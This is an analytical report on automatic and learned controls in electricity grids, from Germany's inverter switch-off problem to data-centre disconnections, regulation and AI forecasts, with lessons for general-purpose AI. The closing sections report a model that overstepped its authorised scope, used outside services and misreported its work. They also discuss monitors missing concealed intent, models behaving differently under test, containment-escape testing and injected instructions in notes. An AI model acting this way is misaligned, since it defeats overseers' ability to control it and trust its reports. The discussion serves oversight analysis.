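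Devices that ignore prices can cause the same problem. The German regulator warns on SMARD, its electricity-market site, that small solar installations can threaten frequency stability because they feed in power whether or not anyone needs it. Their output also tends to rise and fall together because it depends on the sun.

### Germany's 50.2-hertz threshold

Under requirements introduced in 2005 and 2006, generators on Germany's low-voltage network, including solar inverters, had to switch off at once if frequency rose to 50.2 hertz. This was reasonable for a single household, since high frequency means a surplus of power and switching off reduces it. Solar power also played a negligible role at the time, according to Döring of Ecofys, a consultancy that studied the 50.2-hertz problem for the German system operators and others.

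By 2012 Germany had about 31 gigawatts of solar capacity, some 70 per cent of it on the low-voltage network. Döring writes that in the worst case up to about 14 gigawatts could have switched off together. The German economics ministry's *Grid-related ancillary services* puts it at around 9 gigawatts, also based on work by Ecofys. Both figures are far above the 3 gigawatts that the European grid was designed to withstand losing suddenly.

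Suppose a disturbance on a sunny day had left a surplus of 2 gigawatts and pushed frequency to 50.2 hertz. Losing 14 gigawatts would have turned the surplus into a shortage of 12. Frequency would then have fallen towards a second shared threshold, at 49.5 hertz. BMWi reports that wind farms and other small plants with a combined capacity of 27 gigawatts would also have switched off automatically at that frequency. Such a disturbance was quite possible, since frequency in Germany had reached 50.2 hertz during the Italian blackout of 2003 and a European disturbance in 2006, when there was still little solar power to lose.

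A laboratory test of one inverter would not have exposed the danger, because the inverter would have switched off at 50.2 hertz as required. *The German 50.2 Hz problem*, an account of the case by the certification company DNV, concludes that system testing is needed as well as component testing.

The correction was to make the response gradual. New inverters reduce their output as frequency rises, much as a governor does. If 14 gigawatts of solar power fell by 40 per cent for each hertz above 50.2, it would drop by only 560 megawatts at 50.3 hertz. According to pv Europe, the retrofit of older systems above 10 kilowatts spread their switch-off points over different frequencies.

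Each retrofit was usually a software update or a change of settings, but about 400,000 systems needed one. An ordinance of July 2012 set a deadline of the end of 2014. Döring estimated that 8,500 to 11,000 systems could be retrofitted each month, so even at the higher rate the work would take three years. Technicians were only starting around the end of 2012. In August 2014, pv magazine (2014) reported that 200,000 installations were done and that the work had been delayed because it involved so many network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers. The *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011) by FNN, the German forum that writes network rules, had estimated that the solar retrofits would cost €65 million to €175 million. Electricity customers paid for them through network charges and a levy.

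### Data centres that leave the grid together

Data centres have produced a similar problem on the demand side. When voltage dips, a data centre's uninterruptible power supply moves the servers to batteries, and most designs return them to the grid once voltage recovers, typically within milliseconds. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes two features that keep a site off the grid for longer. Some power supplies use a flywheel and a diesel engine, and staff usually have to switch the site back by hand. Many sites also count dips and typically move to backup power after three within one minute. Equipment manufacturers and data centre owners determine this behaviour between them.

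On 10 July 2024 a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia. Automatic controls repeatedly tried to re-energise the line, and each attempt caused a voltage dip. There were six dips, the last five coming 0.5, 15.9, 21.3, 76.2 and 81.7 seconds after the first. At the third, about 1,260 megawatts of data-centre load, slightly more than Hargrave's figure, disconnected and stayed off for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts, none of it disconnected by utility equipment.

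If the third dip and all the later ones had come 45 seconds later, no one-minute period would have contained three dips, and a site with the typical setting would have stayed connected. Both rules were ordinary, and neither the engineers who set the line's controls nor the owners who set the counters had made an obvious mistake. NERC now advises transmission operators to consider data centres when they choose the timing of these attempts.

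The disconnection in July 2026 was two and a half times as large. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, gives the preliminary findings of PJM, the system operator for much of the eastern United States, and the Virginia utility Dominion:

1. At 07:56 a conductor pulled free on a 230-kilovolt line. Relays cleared the fault, and each later attempt to re-energise the line, in two or three cycles.
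2. About 2,970 megawatts of data-centre load moved to backup power.
3. With less power flowing, voltage rose. About a minute later, the high voltage drove off another 1,099 megawatts.
4. Frequency reached 60.092 hertz. PJM cut generation and corrected the imbalance within nine minutes, and the data centres returned within half an hour.

The two losses add up to slightly more than the approximate total of 3,800 megawatts. By Dominion's figures, demand in its area fell by 22 per cent. No relays misoperated, so this event would not raise the misoperation rate. The second group of data centres responded to something the first group had caused, so devices can fail together even if their settings differ.

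The owners had little reason to notice a problem, because the servers kept running, which is what they had paid for. As a commentary in POWER Magazine points out, a data centre's own event log does not record the effect on the grid as a problem. PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu said the data centres were too sensitive and disconnected too early, and compared them to the wind and solar inverters that had done the same.

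### Rules after the fact

In April 2026, NERC's board recorded that planning studies had not predicted the many losses of this kind since 2022 (*Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting*, 2026). An earlier alert had shown that grid organisations generally lacked adequate procedures for data centres. On 4 May, NERC issued an alert at its highest level, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), with seven "Essential Actions". "Computational load" covers ordinary data centres, AI training and cryptocurrency mining.

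The alert's actions would provide much of what was missing in Virginia. Planners should obtain each site's protection settings, including those of its uninterruptible power supplies, and study which faults could make many sites disconnect at once. A change in settings should prompt new studies. Utilities should test sites before full operation, if possible at 10 per cent above and below normal voltage, and install fault recorders. For sites that disconnect themselves, as those in Virginia did, the alert calls only for utilities to work with the owners, where possible, to help the equipment ride through more disturbances.

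Grid organisations had to report their progress by 3 August, but NERC could not penalise them for taking none of the actions. The alert did not go to the data centres' owners, because they were not registered with NERC and its standards did not apply to them. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) adds that these losses happen in seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond.

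Binding rules are on the way. In July FERC ordered NERC to submit the first standards for computational loads by the end of 2026, though Wharton expects minimum ride-through requirements only in 2027. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November. Texas acted earlier, and *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* (Cooper, 2026) said that month that the first sites built to the state's new standard were about to open. Cooper runs ON.energy, which supplies the industry, and because the sites have not opened, they provide no evidence yet that the standard works.

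Existing sites may escape such rules, as many older inverters did. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, reports that MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, decided to apply its full standards only to new data centres. MISO estimates that this exempts up to 30 gigawatts.

### Evidence that learned control works at the edge

The disconnections are well measured, but there is much less independent evidence about the benefits of learned control. RAND researchers modelled two uses of AI during one very cold week in Europe. Software that adjusted heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 per cent. Software that shifted consumption to cheaper hours improved reserves and smoothed demand but had little effect on prices. These modelled results do not show how a real fleet would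 perform or how often households would override the software.

Learned controllers for low-voltage networks are at an earlier stage. NS Energy, in an article that also promotes a trade fair, describes prototypes that the German utility Stadtwerk am See developed with several research institutes. The prototypes used data from an industrial estate in Friedrichshafen to control a simulated grid, where they can reduce peaks and, if necessary, curtail generation. The utility calls the simulation successful, but it is judging its own project and gives no measured comparison with the conventional algorithms it used before.

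The main obstacle may be a lack of measurements. German distribution operators often know very little about the state of individual lines, so they would have to install sensors before a learned controller could use live data. Manuela Linke, who led the research project, also says that some of the algorithms need further training whenever the network's layout changes. Retraining could be a serious burden for a utility with thousands of small networks.

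### Precedent, or authority nobody granted?

Supporters of learned models could cite all this as a precedent. Learned forecasts already help determine when real batteries charge and discharge, without a system operator approving each action. A battery's ratings limit what one bad forecast can do, and an inverter's fixed voltage curve can keep working whatever schedule the software sends. Swissgrid's Autopilot divides work in a similar way.

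But a precedent for automatic authority is useful only if someone examined the evidence before granting it. At the grid edge, authority came mainly from ownership. Households do not ask a system operator which software may schedule their batteries, and connection rules mostly cover a device's electrical behavior, not what decides its schedule. Early rules required little even of electrical behavior. EPRI's *Current Status of Equipment and Practices* shows that the 2003 version of IEEE 1547 did not require devices to ride through disturbances or support standard communications.

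Germany's threshold is an awkward case for both views, because the authorities approved that behaviour and even made it compulsory. They approved it for individual devices when there were few of them, and the approval stayed in force as their number grew. Such an approval should therefore state how much capacity it covers.

The German inverters and the Virginian dip counters followed deterministic rules and were narrow in scope, but they still failed, or could have failed, together. But the effects of such rules can be calculated. Once Ecofys knew the threshold, it could estimate how much solar power the grid would lose at 50.2 hertz. A fleet that follows learned forecasts may have no threshold to look up, so someone would have to run its software on many combinations of price and weather to find the largest simultaneous change. Such a fleet is easier to correct, because a company that schedules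 every battery from one server can change them all in a day, while Germany needed years of site visits. A faulty update would spread just as quickly, though.

System operators could cap the capacity that runs on one program, as they could for inverter firmware. A 5-kilowatt battery that switches from full charging to full discharging changes the grid's balance by 10 kilowatts, so 300,000 of them switching together under one program would reach the 3,000-megawatt imbalance that the European grid was designed to withstand. Well before that point, a system operator could treat the fleet as a single element under N-1 and require random delays or a limit on its rate of change, both written in ordinary code. The operator would not need to understand the price forecast, but it would need to know which devices share a program, which a list of what is connected where does not include.

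## Forecasts of when learned models will act on the transmission grid

A system operator has to decide whether a learned model may act on the transmission grid, but few published forecasts give a date for that decision. Most describe a task for the model and a condition, usually that a person keeps the final say.

### What operators and researchers expect

NERC surveyed the industry for a November 2024 white paper and took the position that the operator should have the final input on any action AI generates. NERC set no end date for this position. Read strictly, the position would rule out Swissgrid's Autopilot, which issues orders without an operator's approval.

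NERC's later work has been preparatory. One of its working groups is writing the short paper on AI in protection, and Texas RE (2026) held a talk in March on uses of AI in grid operations and ways to reduce the risks. NERC is also a founding member of SAFERai.power, an EPRI initiative whose other founders include PJM, MISO and the utility Duke Energy. According to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*, the group will write a risk framework that separates levels of autonomy and tiers of use, and plans templates for documenting risks and an open-source assessment toolkit. Such a framework could eventually support different rules for different functions, whereas NERC's 2024 position applies one rule to all of them.

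PJM says it had to order a utility to disconnect customers during a windstorm in 2022, before another failure could start a cascade. There were 16 transmission outages at the time, but PJM's tools and procedures suit problems with one outage and one overloaded line. Researchers later developed a method that calculates how much load to shed and uses machine learning to suggest which distribution lines to disconnect. The method succeeded in tests, but *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) reports that an operator would still have to verify each plan before PJM sent it out.

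PJM's experience also shows why a model's technical readiness is a poor guide to when it will enter service. A learned model forecast power exchanges with some neighbouring grids exceptionally well, and PJM planned to put it into service, but ended the project because its volunteer team had other jobs and no time to maintain the model. PJM's AI strategy covers only about the next 18 months and consists mainly of learning and experiments.

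In Australia, AEMO and the national science agency CSIRO drew up a technology roadmap in 2022 for the coming decade. It treats AI as continuous research, with repeated redesign over a long period to deal with problems of trust and safety. Kelly (2024), in *Global Power System Transformation Research Topic 3*, describes one project that followed. He divides an operator's work into making sense of events, deciding what to do and acting. The project's prototype helps operators make sense of events by grouping large numbers of alarms into incidents and comparing them with past ones. In Kelly's ideal control room, the software might also propose actions. Such software is meant to help with workload, since the data keep growing while the number of operators is likely to stay about the same.

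The widest survey appears in *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, by CIGRE, an international association of power engineers. The survey had 109 participants in 26 countries, 58 of them system operators. CIGRE's working group chose five applications for their maturity and the industry's interest in them: renewable energy forecasts, security assessment, alarm management, visual inspection and congestion management. Only congestion management comes close to acting on the grid. The survey ended in early 2023, before Swissgrid had begun its proof of concept, so it is weak evidence of what operators expect now.

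Newer research programmes have similar aims. In *A Roadmap Towards Agentic Intelligence in Power Systems*, Zhang and Xie (2025) want AI agents to run grid simulation software under human guidance. EPRI (2026) presented projects including automated planning studies, an assistant for electromagnetic transient modelling, and faster unit commitment (calculating which power plants to start and stop).

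| Source | Function | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC, 2024 | Any action that AI generates | None | The operator has the final input |
| Walter and colleagues | Load-shedding plans | None | An operator verifies each plan |
| Kelly | Explaining alarms, perhaps proposing actions | Within a ten-year roadmap from 2022 | The prototype is mature and secure enough |
| CIGRE | Five applications, including congestion management | None | Human judgement keeps its role |
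| Zhang and Xie | Simulation studies | None | Engineers stay in control |

None of these forecasts would be wrong if learned models never acted in closed loop, and none predicts when they will.

### An older forecast of an autonomous grid

Earlier forecasts were bolder. In an article that seems to date from 2019, researchers and vendors told Utility Dive, a trade publication, that AI would make power system management "fully autonomous in real time". Yingchen Zhang of the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory said the goal was to take system operators "out of the loop". He gave no date and expected it to take time and trials, because a wrong decision could black out a whole system. Duke Energy planned to deploy AI within three to five years to "more fully automate" analytics, outage management and power flow.

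The evidence at the time was limited. A neural network at Argonne National Laboratory responded to line failures 12 times faster than operators, but only in simulation. The article presents a real trial as a first step towards an autonomous grid, but that trial involved the batteries of four houses in Colorado.

Learned models do not yet have full autonomy on the transmission grid. The Autopilot took over one function in one country in 2025, and PJM and ERCOT still describe learned models as support for operators. A later report for the US Department of Energy, *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, also expects AI to assist decisions. But AI use has grown. EPRI's Jeremy Renshaw told Utility Dive that executives who had been sceptical of AI five years earlier were now using it in innovative projects.

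Duke's own forecast is almost impossible to score because any increase in automation would fit its wording, "more fully". Duke's membership of SAFERai.power suggests only that it still considers readiness an open question.

The same article's reasons for caution have held up better than its headline forecast. Kibaek Kim of Argonne said utilities were reluctant partly because researchers did not fully understand why neural networks work so well, and he did not know when they would. Matt Schnugg of GE Digital said machine learning has the most impact on events that have happened many times. By that standard, learned models should handle functions that involve thousands of similar decisions a year well before they handle one that may go years between faults.

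### The European Union's deadline

The clearest date is 2 December 2027, when the EU AI Act's duties for developers of high-risk systems are due to start. EU lawmakers postponed them from August 2026. Developers must manage the risks, keep logs, document accuracy and design for human oversight. The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management and operation of the electricity supply. As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property.

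A learned relay would almost certainly fall under the definition, but an ordinary relay would not, because the Act excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. A balancing program is harder to classify because most of its errors only cost money, but a very bad one could use up the reserves that protect the grid.

The Act's requirement for human oversight does not mean that a person must approve each action. People must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, disregard or reverse its output and stop it. The measures have to suit the system's risk and degree of autonomy. For remote biometric identification, by contrast, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers could have written a similar rule for electricity, and did not. An operator who supervises a program and can switch it off would therefore probably satisfy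 the Act. (Switzerland is outside the EU, so the Act does not directly govern Swissgrid's use of the Autopilot at home.)

It is less clear what oversight would mean for a relay that trips within milliseconds. An operator could disable the relay beforehand or restore the line afterwards, but could not act fast enough to stop a trip.

Oversight also requires people who understand the grid. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* warns that adopting AI may condition people not to understand the system the AI depends on. If so, an operator could have the legal power to intervene but not know when to use it.

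Under the Act, a developer can describe planned changes in the first assessment, and a model that keeps learning may then change within those bounds without a new assessment. For electricity, developers carry out the assessment themselves, which is a weaker check than a reliability coordinator's review of an American remedial action scheme. The postponement therefore removes a source of delay, but probably not the main reason that operators wait.

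### Rules in the United States

The United States has no equivalent deadline. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) reports that, as of August 2026, no state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations, and only Arizona had opened a formal examination. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that on 17 September, New York's regulator gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI and disclose their procedures for it. The regulator will evaluate those procedures, but its order sets no limits on what AI may do.

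Cybersecurity rules may affect the timing sooner. NERC's critical infrastructure protection standards cover the computers that monitor or control the bulk grid. Energy Central points out that these standards contain nothing for or against AI, since NERC wrote almost all of them before generative AI became prominent. But they require utilities to control access, manage changes and assess vulnerabilities, which Mondaq warns may be difficult with models that change often or run with little human oversight. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* already lists access by AI tools among the lessons from FERC's latest audits.

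These rules favour a model with fixed weights. A utility that installs a new version twice a year can document and test each change. That is much harder when the model retrains every night.

### A likely order of functions

None of these forecasts ranks the functions that learned models might take over. The order below is an inference based on how often each function produces evidence about its performance, whether anyone can check or correct an action before it does harm, and how well existing controls already do the job.

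| Function | Evidence from normal operation | Chance to correct a mistake | What would count against its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Balancing energy | About 35,000 quarter-hours a year | Usually good, within minutes | A learned model's wrong order contributes to a loss of supply |
| 2. Voltage set-points | A new measurement every few seconds | Good if each change is small | Operators let learned models switch lines while still approving their set-points |
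| 3. Network switching | Perhaps a few actions a day | Poor afterwards, but an N-1 study can check the action beforehand | Learned models arm remedial action schemes before any of them switches lines |
| 4. RAS arming | Only when a monitored line trips | Poor, because the mistake stays hidden until then | Learned relays gain the power to trip lines before learned models arm any scheme |
| 5. Fault protection | About one fault in three years on a 100-kilometre line | None before the breaker opens | A utility lets a learned relay trip a transmission line with no conventional relay able to overrule it, while the other functions remain advisory |

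Evidence of reliability accumulates much faster for a balancing program than for a protective relay. By the 3/n rule, showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. A balancing program runs through about that many quarter-hours in a month, though neighbouring quarter-hours are too alike to count as fully independent. A relay on a 100-kilometre line would need about 9,300 years to encounter 3,000 faults at the Chinese fault rate.

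**Balancing energy** comes first because Switzerland has already used a learned model for it, and because older reserves cover most errors. The Autopilot took about 18 months to go from a proof of concept to closed-loop operation. If another operator started in late 2026 and took twice as long, it would finish in late 2029. If several operators tried and none had succeeded by then, the Swiss case would look like an exception. The other four functions have no comparable record from which to estimate a date.

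**Voltage set-points** are the targets that generators' voltage regulators hold. A learned model could choose the targets while the existing regulators kept making the fast adjustments, and ordinary code could cap each change. Suppose voltage is at 1.02 times normal, the upper limit is 1.05, and the model may raise the target by at most 0.005 every five minutes. If the model wrongly raised the target by the maximum each time, voltage would take about half an hour to reach the limit. Balancing still comes first in this forecast because voltage is local, so distant plants can't make up for a mistake as they can with frequency. The cap also wouldn't help if voltage were already rising quickly for another reason.

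**Network switching** changes power flows immediately, so the check has to come first. Software can run an N-1 study on a proposed layout, as it can for a voltage target, but the study may miss something. One in Europe did when its model left out a device joining two parts of a substation.

**RAS arming** decides what a remedial action scheme will do if a line trips. If a learned model did the arming, the scheme's ordinary logic would still carry out the action. In the earlier example of two 500-megawatt lines, a combined flow of 720 megawatts means the scheme must disconnect 400 megawatts of generation if one line trips. If the model armed it for only 200, nothing would look wrong until a line tripped and left 520 megawatts on the other.

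Requiring the model to arm at least as much as the engineers' table does would be an obvious safeguard, but it would remove most of the benefit. At 510 megawatts, the table calls for disconnecting 200 megawatts when 10 would be enough, and a model could avoid disconnecting the other 190 only if it were allowed to arm less than the table requires. The utility would instead have to simulate each of the model's choices before allowing it.

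The ranking is least certain in placing switching before RAS arming. Arming has no effect on a healthy grid, and a learned arming model could fit into a formal review that the United States already has. A probabilistic reliability rule would also help arming, and if one is adopted early, arming could come first.

**Fault protection** is likely to be the last function handed to learned models because a wrong trip takes effect at once, no trusted calculation can check it in time, and existing relays usually work well. Pooling evidence across lines could shorten the wait. One model running in shadow mode on all of China's lines above 220 kilovolts would be tested on 3,000 faults in about 18 months. This would establish its average performance across the network, but it could still perform much worse on a few unusual lines. Small supporting functions, such as the neural network that detects residual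 arcs, can come much earlier because a conventional relay backs them up.

The growth of solar, wind and batteries could also lead utilities to use learned models for protection ahead of some other uses. During a fault, an inverter typically supplies little more than its normal current, which makes the fault harder for a conventional relay to recognise. If relays began to miss many such faults, utilities would lose more by waiting to adopt learned models for protection.

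## What the history suggests about general-purpose AI

An engineer can list the inputs and outputs of each function in that ranking. Nobody can do this for a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, because it can attempt almost any task a user describes. Supporters of more autonomy for such models can point out that grids have relied on automatic devices for about a century, and opponents can reply that those devices did far narrower jobs. The assistants that laboratories are building for control rooms are the nearest thing to a test case.

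### Language models in the control room

The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, now the National Laboratory of the Rockies, is developing eGridGPT to help operators make decisions. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* describes roughly this sequence:

1. An operator asks a question in ordinary language, for example whether the grid would stay stable after a certain fault.
2. The language model writes a short program that collects the data and runs conventional study software.
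3. If the study shows cascading outages, the model writes another program to look for a remedy, such as re-dispatching generators or switching a line.
4. A digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid that takes in live measurements, tests the remedy.
5. The operator reviews the recommendation and decides.

The 2019 model of the western interconnection in the laboratory's simulator has 15,973 buses and 265 remedial action schemes, so it might expose the kind of interaction between schemes that contributed to the 2011 blackout. The language model has no authority over the grid, but it strongly influences the evidence because it selects which data to collect and which studies to run. An operator who saw only the final recommendation might not notice that it had left out an important outage.

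An alarm tool from the same project would have similar influence. The laboratory estimates that control rooms in Texas could receive more than 100,000 alarms a day during the winter storm of 2021, compared with about 1,000 on an average day. That is more than one a second, so operators could not check a summary against the original alarms. A tool that left out the wrong alarm could do serious harm without operating a breaker, as the failure of FirstEnergy's alarm software did in 2003.

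*Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents a version of the alarm tool that runs on local computers, since utilities avoid the cloud for security reasons. It gives no test results but lists obstacles: AI gives probabilistic answers about a grid that follows physical laws, the training data may lack extreme events, and confidentiality agreements make much of that data unavailable.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) is working with Amazon Web Services on tools for emergencies such as hurricanes, wildfires and cyberattacks. The tools combine a learned model with explicit knowledge of the grid's physics, and a person would still make each decision. According to the trade site AZoM, PNNL's engineers will test the tools on simulated scenarios in the laboratory's operations centre. PNNL and Amazon have not announced any results.

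PNNL's Todd Hay argues that operators need such tools because people can't keep up with data centres, whose demand can change within tens of milliseconds. But an assistant that waits for a person to decide would also be too slow. It could help operators prepare for a sudden change, but an automatic control would have to respond when the change happens.

EPRI's automated planning studies and modelling assistant also produce work for engineers to use. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is paying for more tools that support operators in real time. None of these projects lets a language model act on the grid by itself, and none seems to have reported results that would justify doing so.

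### Four lessons from older controls

The argument by analogy is that grid operators came to accept machines that act without approval, so developers and users of general-purpose AI should copy what worked. That might mean granting authority for a specific function rather than to a whole system, keeping independent backups, re-examining the system after every change, and making sure that someone can revoke the authority.

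Granting authority by function has the best record. Engineers approve a relay to trip a particular line, and Swissgrid let the Autopilot order reserves but not run the control room. This did not prevent the 2011 blackout, though, in which two automatic schemes each did their approved job and together made things worse. A general model could hold many permissions at once. A utility might let it read network drawings for one task and send email for another. Neither permission is dangerous by itself, but together they would let the model send the drawings to anyone, so someone has to approve the combination too.

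The grid has many backups, and some have caused harm, such as the backup zones of distance relays that helped spread the 2003 blackout. How much a backup helps also depends on whether it fails independently of the system it backs up. Suppose an AI agent attempts a harmful action in 1 task out of 1,000, and a monitoring program misses 1 harmful action in 100. If their errors are independent, a harmful action gets through in 1 task out of 100,000. If the monitor is a similar model with the same kinds of blind spots, it might miss half of the agent's harmful actions, and the rate rises to 1 in 2,000.

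OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another can prevent or limit harm. But the monitoring layer relies partly on reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works, which OpenAI acknowledges is less effective when the model leaves out its intention to cheat. A backup relay doesn't have this weakness because it measures the current and voltage itself.

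Recent experience with AI strongly supports re-examination after every change. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the update was better at completing difficult tasks without help but had regressed in two areas, including honesty about what it had and hadn't done. Good results from the earlier version would not have revealed this. Grid history also shows that a system may need re-examination even when nothing inside it has changed. Germany's solar inverters still followed the rule that the authorities had approved, but there were far more of them.

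Authority has been easier to withdraw from some grid controls than from others. Operators can take over from automatic generation control at any time, but changing the German inverters took years of site visits. OpenAI has proposed a useful default for training AI models. The affected run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

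Stopping a model doesn't undo what it has already done, just as reconnecting customers doesn't undo the damage from a blackout. OpenAI therefore also wants developers to be able to find every later use of a misaligned model's output, for example as training data for another model. Withdrawing a model's authority also requires someone who can take over its job. If a language model had summarised a control room's alarms for ten years, the operators might be out of practice at reading them.

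### Where the analogy breaks down

A relay can do only what its wiring allows, and engineers approve exactly that. A general agent may be able to do more than it is permitted to do. For example, it may have permission to edit only one file, while its account also lets it open others, run programs or contact outside services. Whether it stays within its permission then depends partly on its own behaviour.

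That behaviour was the other area in which GPT-6.1 Astra had regressed. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story, says that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. It went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use external tools or services when this could be unsafe. OpenAI found the problem in testing and did not release the model to the public, which is also evidence that tests can work. Relays do not need such a test, though, because they have no external services to try to use.

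The problem is also hard to correct. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and "laziness", where a model gives up when it meets an obstacle. Relay settings have a similar trade-off between missed faults and needless trips, but engineers can calculate the effect of changing them. Retraining a language model to ask permission more often may change how it behaves in thousands of unrelated tasks.

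General-purpose models also change faster than relay designs. Engineers have had since the 1920s to learn how distance relays fail, whereas OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra a month or so after its predecessor. Under NERC's rules, an owner may take 120 days to decide whether one relay operation was correct. If a new model version came out every month, three or four would appear before that deadline, and a finding about one version might no longer apply to the model in use. A utility could avoid this by keeping a fixed copy on its own computers for years, but it would give up improvements and learn less from other users as they moved to newer versions.

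Nobody can list a general system's tasks in advance, and much of the evidence considered so far depends on such a list. The 3/n rule, for example, holds only for tasks drawn from the same mixture as the trials. If users keep inventing new tasks, there is no fixed mixture to draw from. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues argue that a large model's strong benchmark score does not show that the whole vehicle or robot using it will stay within its limits or fail safely in unforeseen conditions.

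Tests of a general model are also less reliable because a language model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. A relay responds to a current in the same way on a test bench as in a substation. OpenAI has proposed that developers track this behaviour in models and set thresholds that block a model from going further, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Evidence from shadow mode would also be weaker if the model could tell that its output had no effect.

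Investigators can't rely on the model's own account after a failure either, as GPT-6.1 Astra's misreporting shows. OpenAI proposes keeping transcripts in storage that nobody can alter. These would show what the model did, much as a relay's event record does for a relay, but not necessarily why the model did it.

### Safety cases and the review of a remedial action scheme

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers took an interest in them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes structured safety documents for the most advanced reinforcement learning runs. The table compares the proposal with PRC-012-2, the American standard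 for remedial action schemes.

| | Remedial action scheme | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What needs approval | A scheme before it enters service or its logic changes | A training run before it continues |
| Who can refuse | The reliability coordinator, until the owner resolves its objections | Several senior OpenAI executives, each with a veto |
| What reviewers assume may fail | One component, so that the scheme acts by mistake or doesn't work fully | The training meant to prevent harmful behaviour |
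| What limits the harm | The grid's own margins, as the owner's studies must show | Containment, live monitoring and an automatic pause |
| After an incident | The owner helps to analyse it, normally within 120 days | Developers investigate the root cause |

The September proposal covers only training, while the review of a remedial action scheme covers what happens in service. By November, OpenAI had extended its process to require a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before release to the public.

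OpenAI's executives are reviewing their own company's work, and they have commercial reasons to approve it. A reliability coordinator doesn't profit from a scheme in the same way. OpenAI partly addressed this by signing agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will send a team of six for four months to examine, among other things, whether training has rewarded models for working against their developers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Even so, the right to publish a critical report gives Apollo less power than a coordinator has to hold up a scheme.

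The two reviews also differ in what they can prove. In the earlier example of two 500-megawatt lines, the owner can calculate that tripping 400 megawatts of generation by mistake would leave the grid within its limits. The equivalent for an AI model would be showing that it can't escape its containment whatever it does. OpenAI tests this by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet. These tests may find a way out, but they can't prove that none exists, just as a search for a neural network's worst dispatch may miss it. OpenAI accepts that its safety cases can't yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, and calls them an "aspirational north star".

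thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that even the full list of measures would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and is wary of relying on lists of risks. The overlooked interaction in the 2011 blackout supports this concern. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. Grid practice is closer to his view than one might expect. NERC counts needless trips as misoperations even when they do no harm, and this gives engineers many more mistakes to learn from.

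OpenAI's process is voluntary. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company has also suggested common standards that would require every developer to demonstrate its safeguards before a model passed a set level of capability, but it leaves open how anyone would enforce them. On the grid, more than 15 years passed between the first version of the review standard and an enforceable one. The schemes kept operating during that time, but each could take only a fixed set of actions.

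### A general model behind a narrow interface

Much of this would matter less if a general model could act only through a narrow interface. For example, if ordinary code enforced the earlier 20-megawatt limit on adjustments to a battery's output, the limit would work equally well whether a small neural network or a large language model chose the adjustment. On this view, regulators should judge a general model restricted this way as a narrow control.

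Zheng and colleagues similarly want large models to act as "constrained assistants", with separate checks on their output wherever a correct output can be formally defined. Each interface would have a written contract stating the conditions in which the model should work and the properties its output should have. If those conditions no longer held, the program would have to report "unknown" instead of guessing. Zheng and colleagues present this as a research agenda and have not tested it on a power grid.

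A more useful example than the battery might be a language model that reads weather reports, maintenance notes and alarms, and selects one of ten switching plans that engineers have already studied. Before any switching takes place, conventional software runs an N-1 study on the selected plan and rejects the plan if it fails. No one can list every possible input, because a maintenance note can contain any text, including a sentence that the model mistakes for an instruction. But a misleading note can only lead the model to choose a worse plan from the same ten.

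This argument works only if the interface is the model's only way to affect anything. As described, eGridGPT would not qualify, because it writes programs, and a program can do whatever the account running it permits. The utility would have to run the model without network access or other tools, and let it return only a number from one to ten. GPT-6.1 Astra's attempts to use outside services show why instructing a model to stay within the interface would not be enough.

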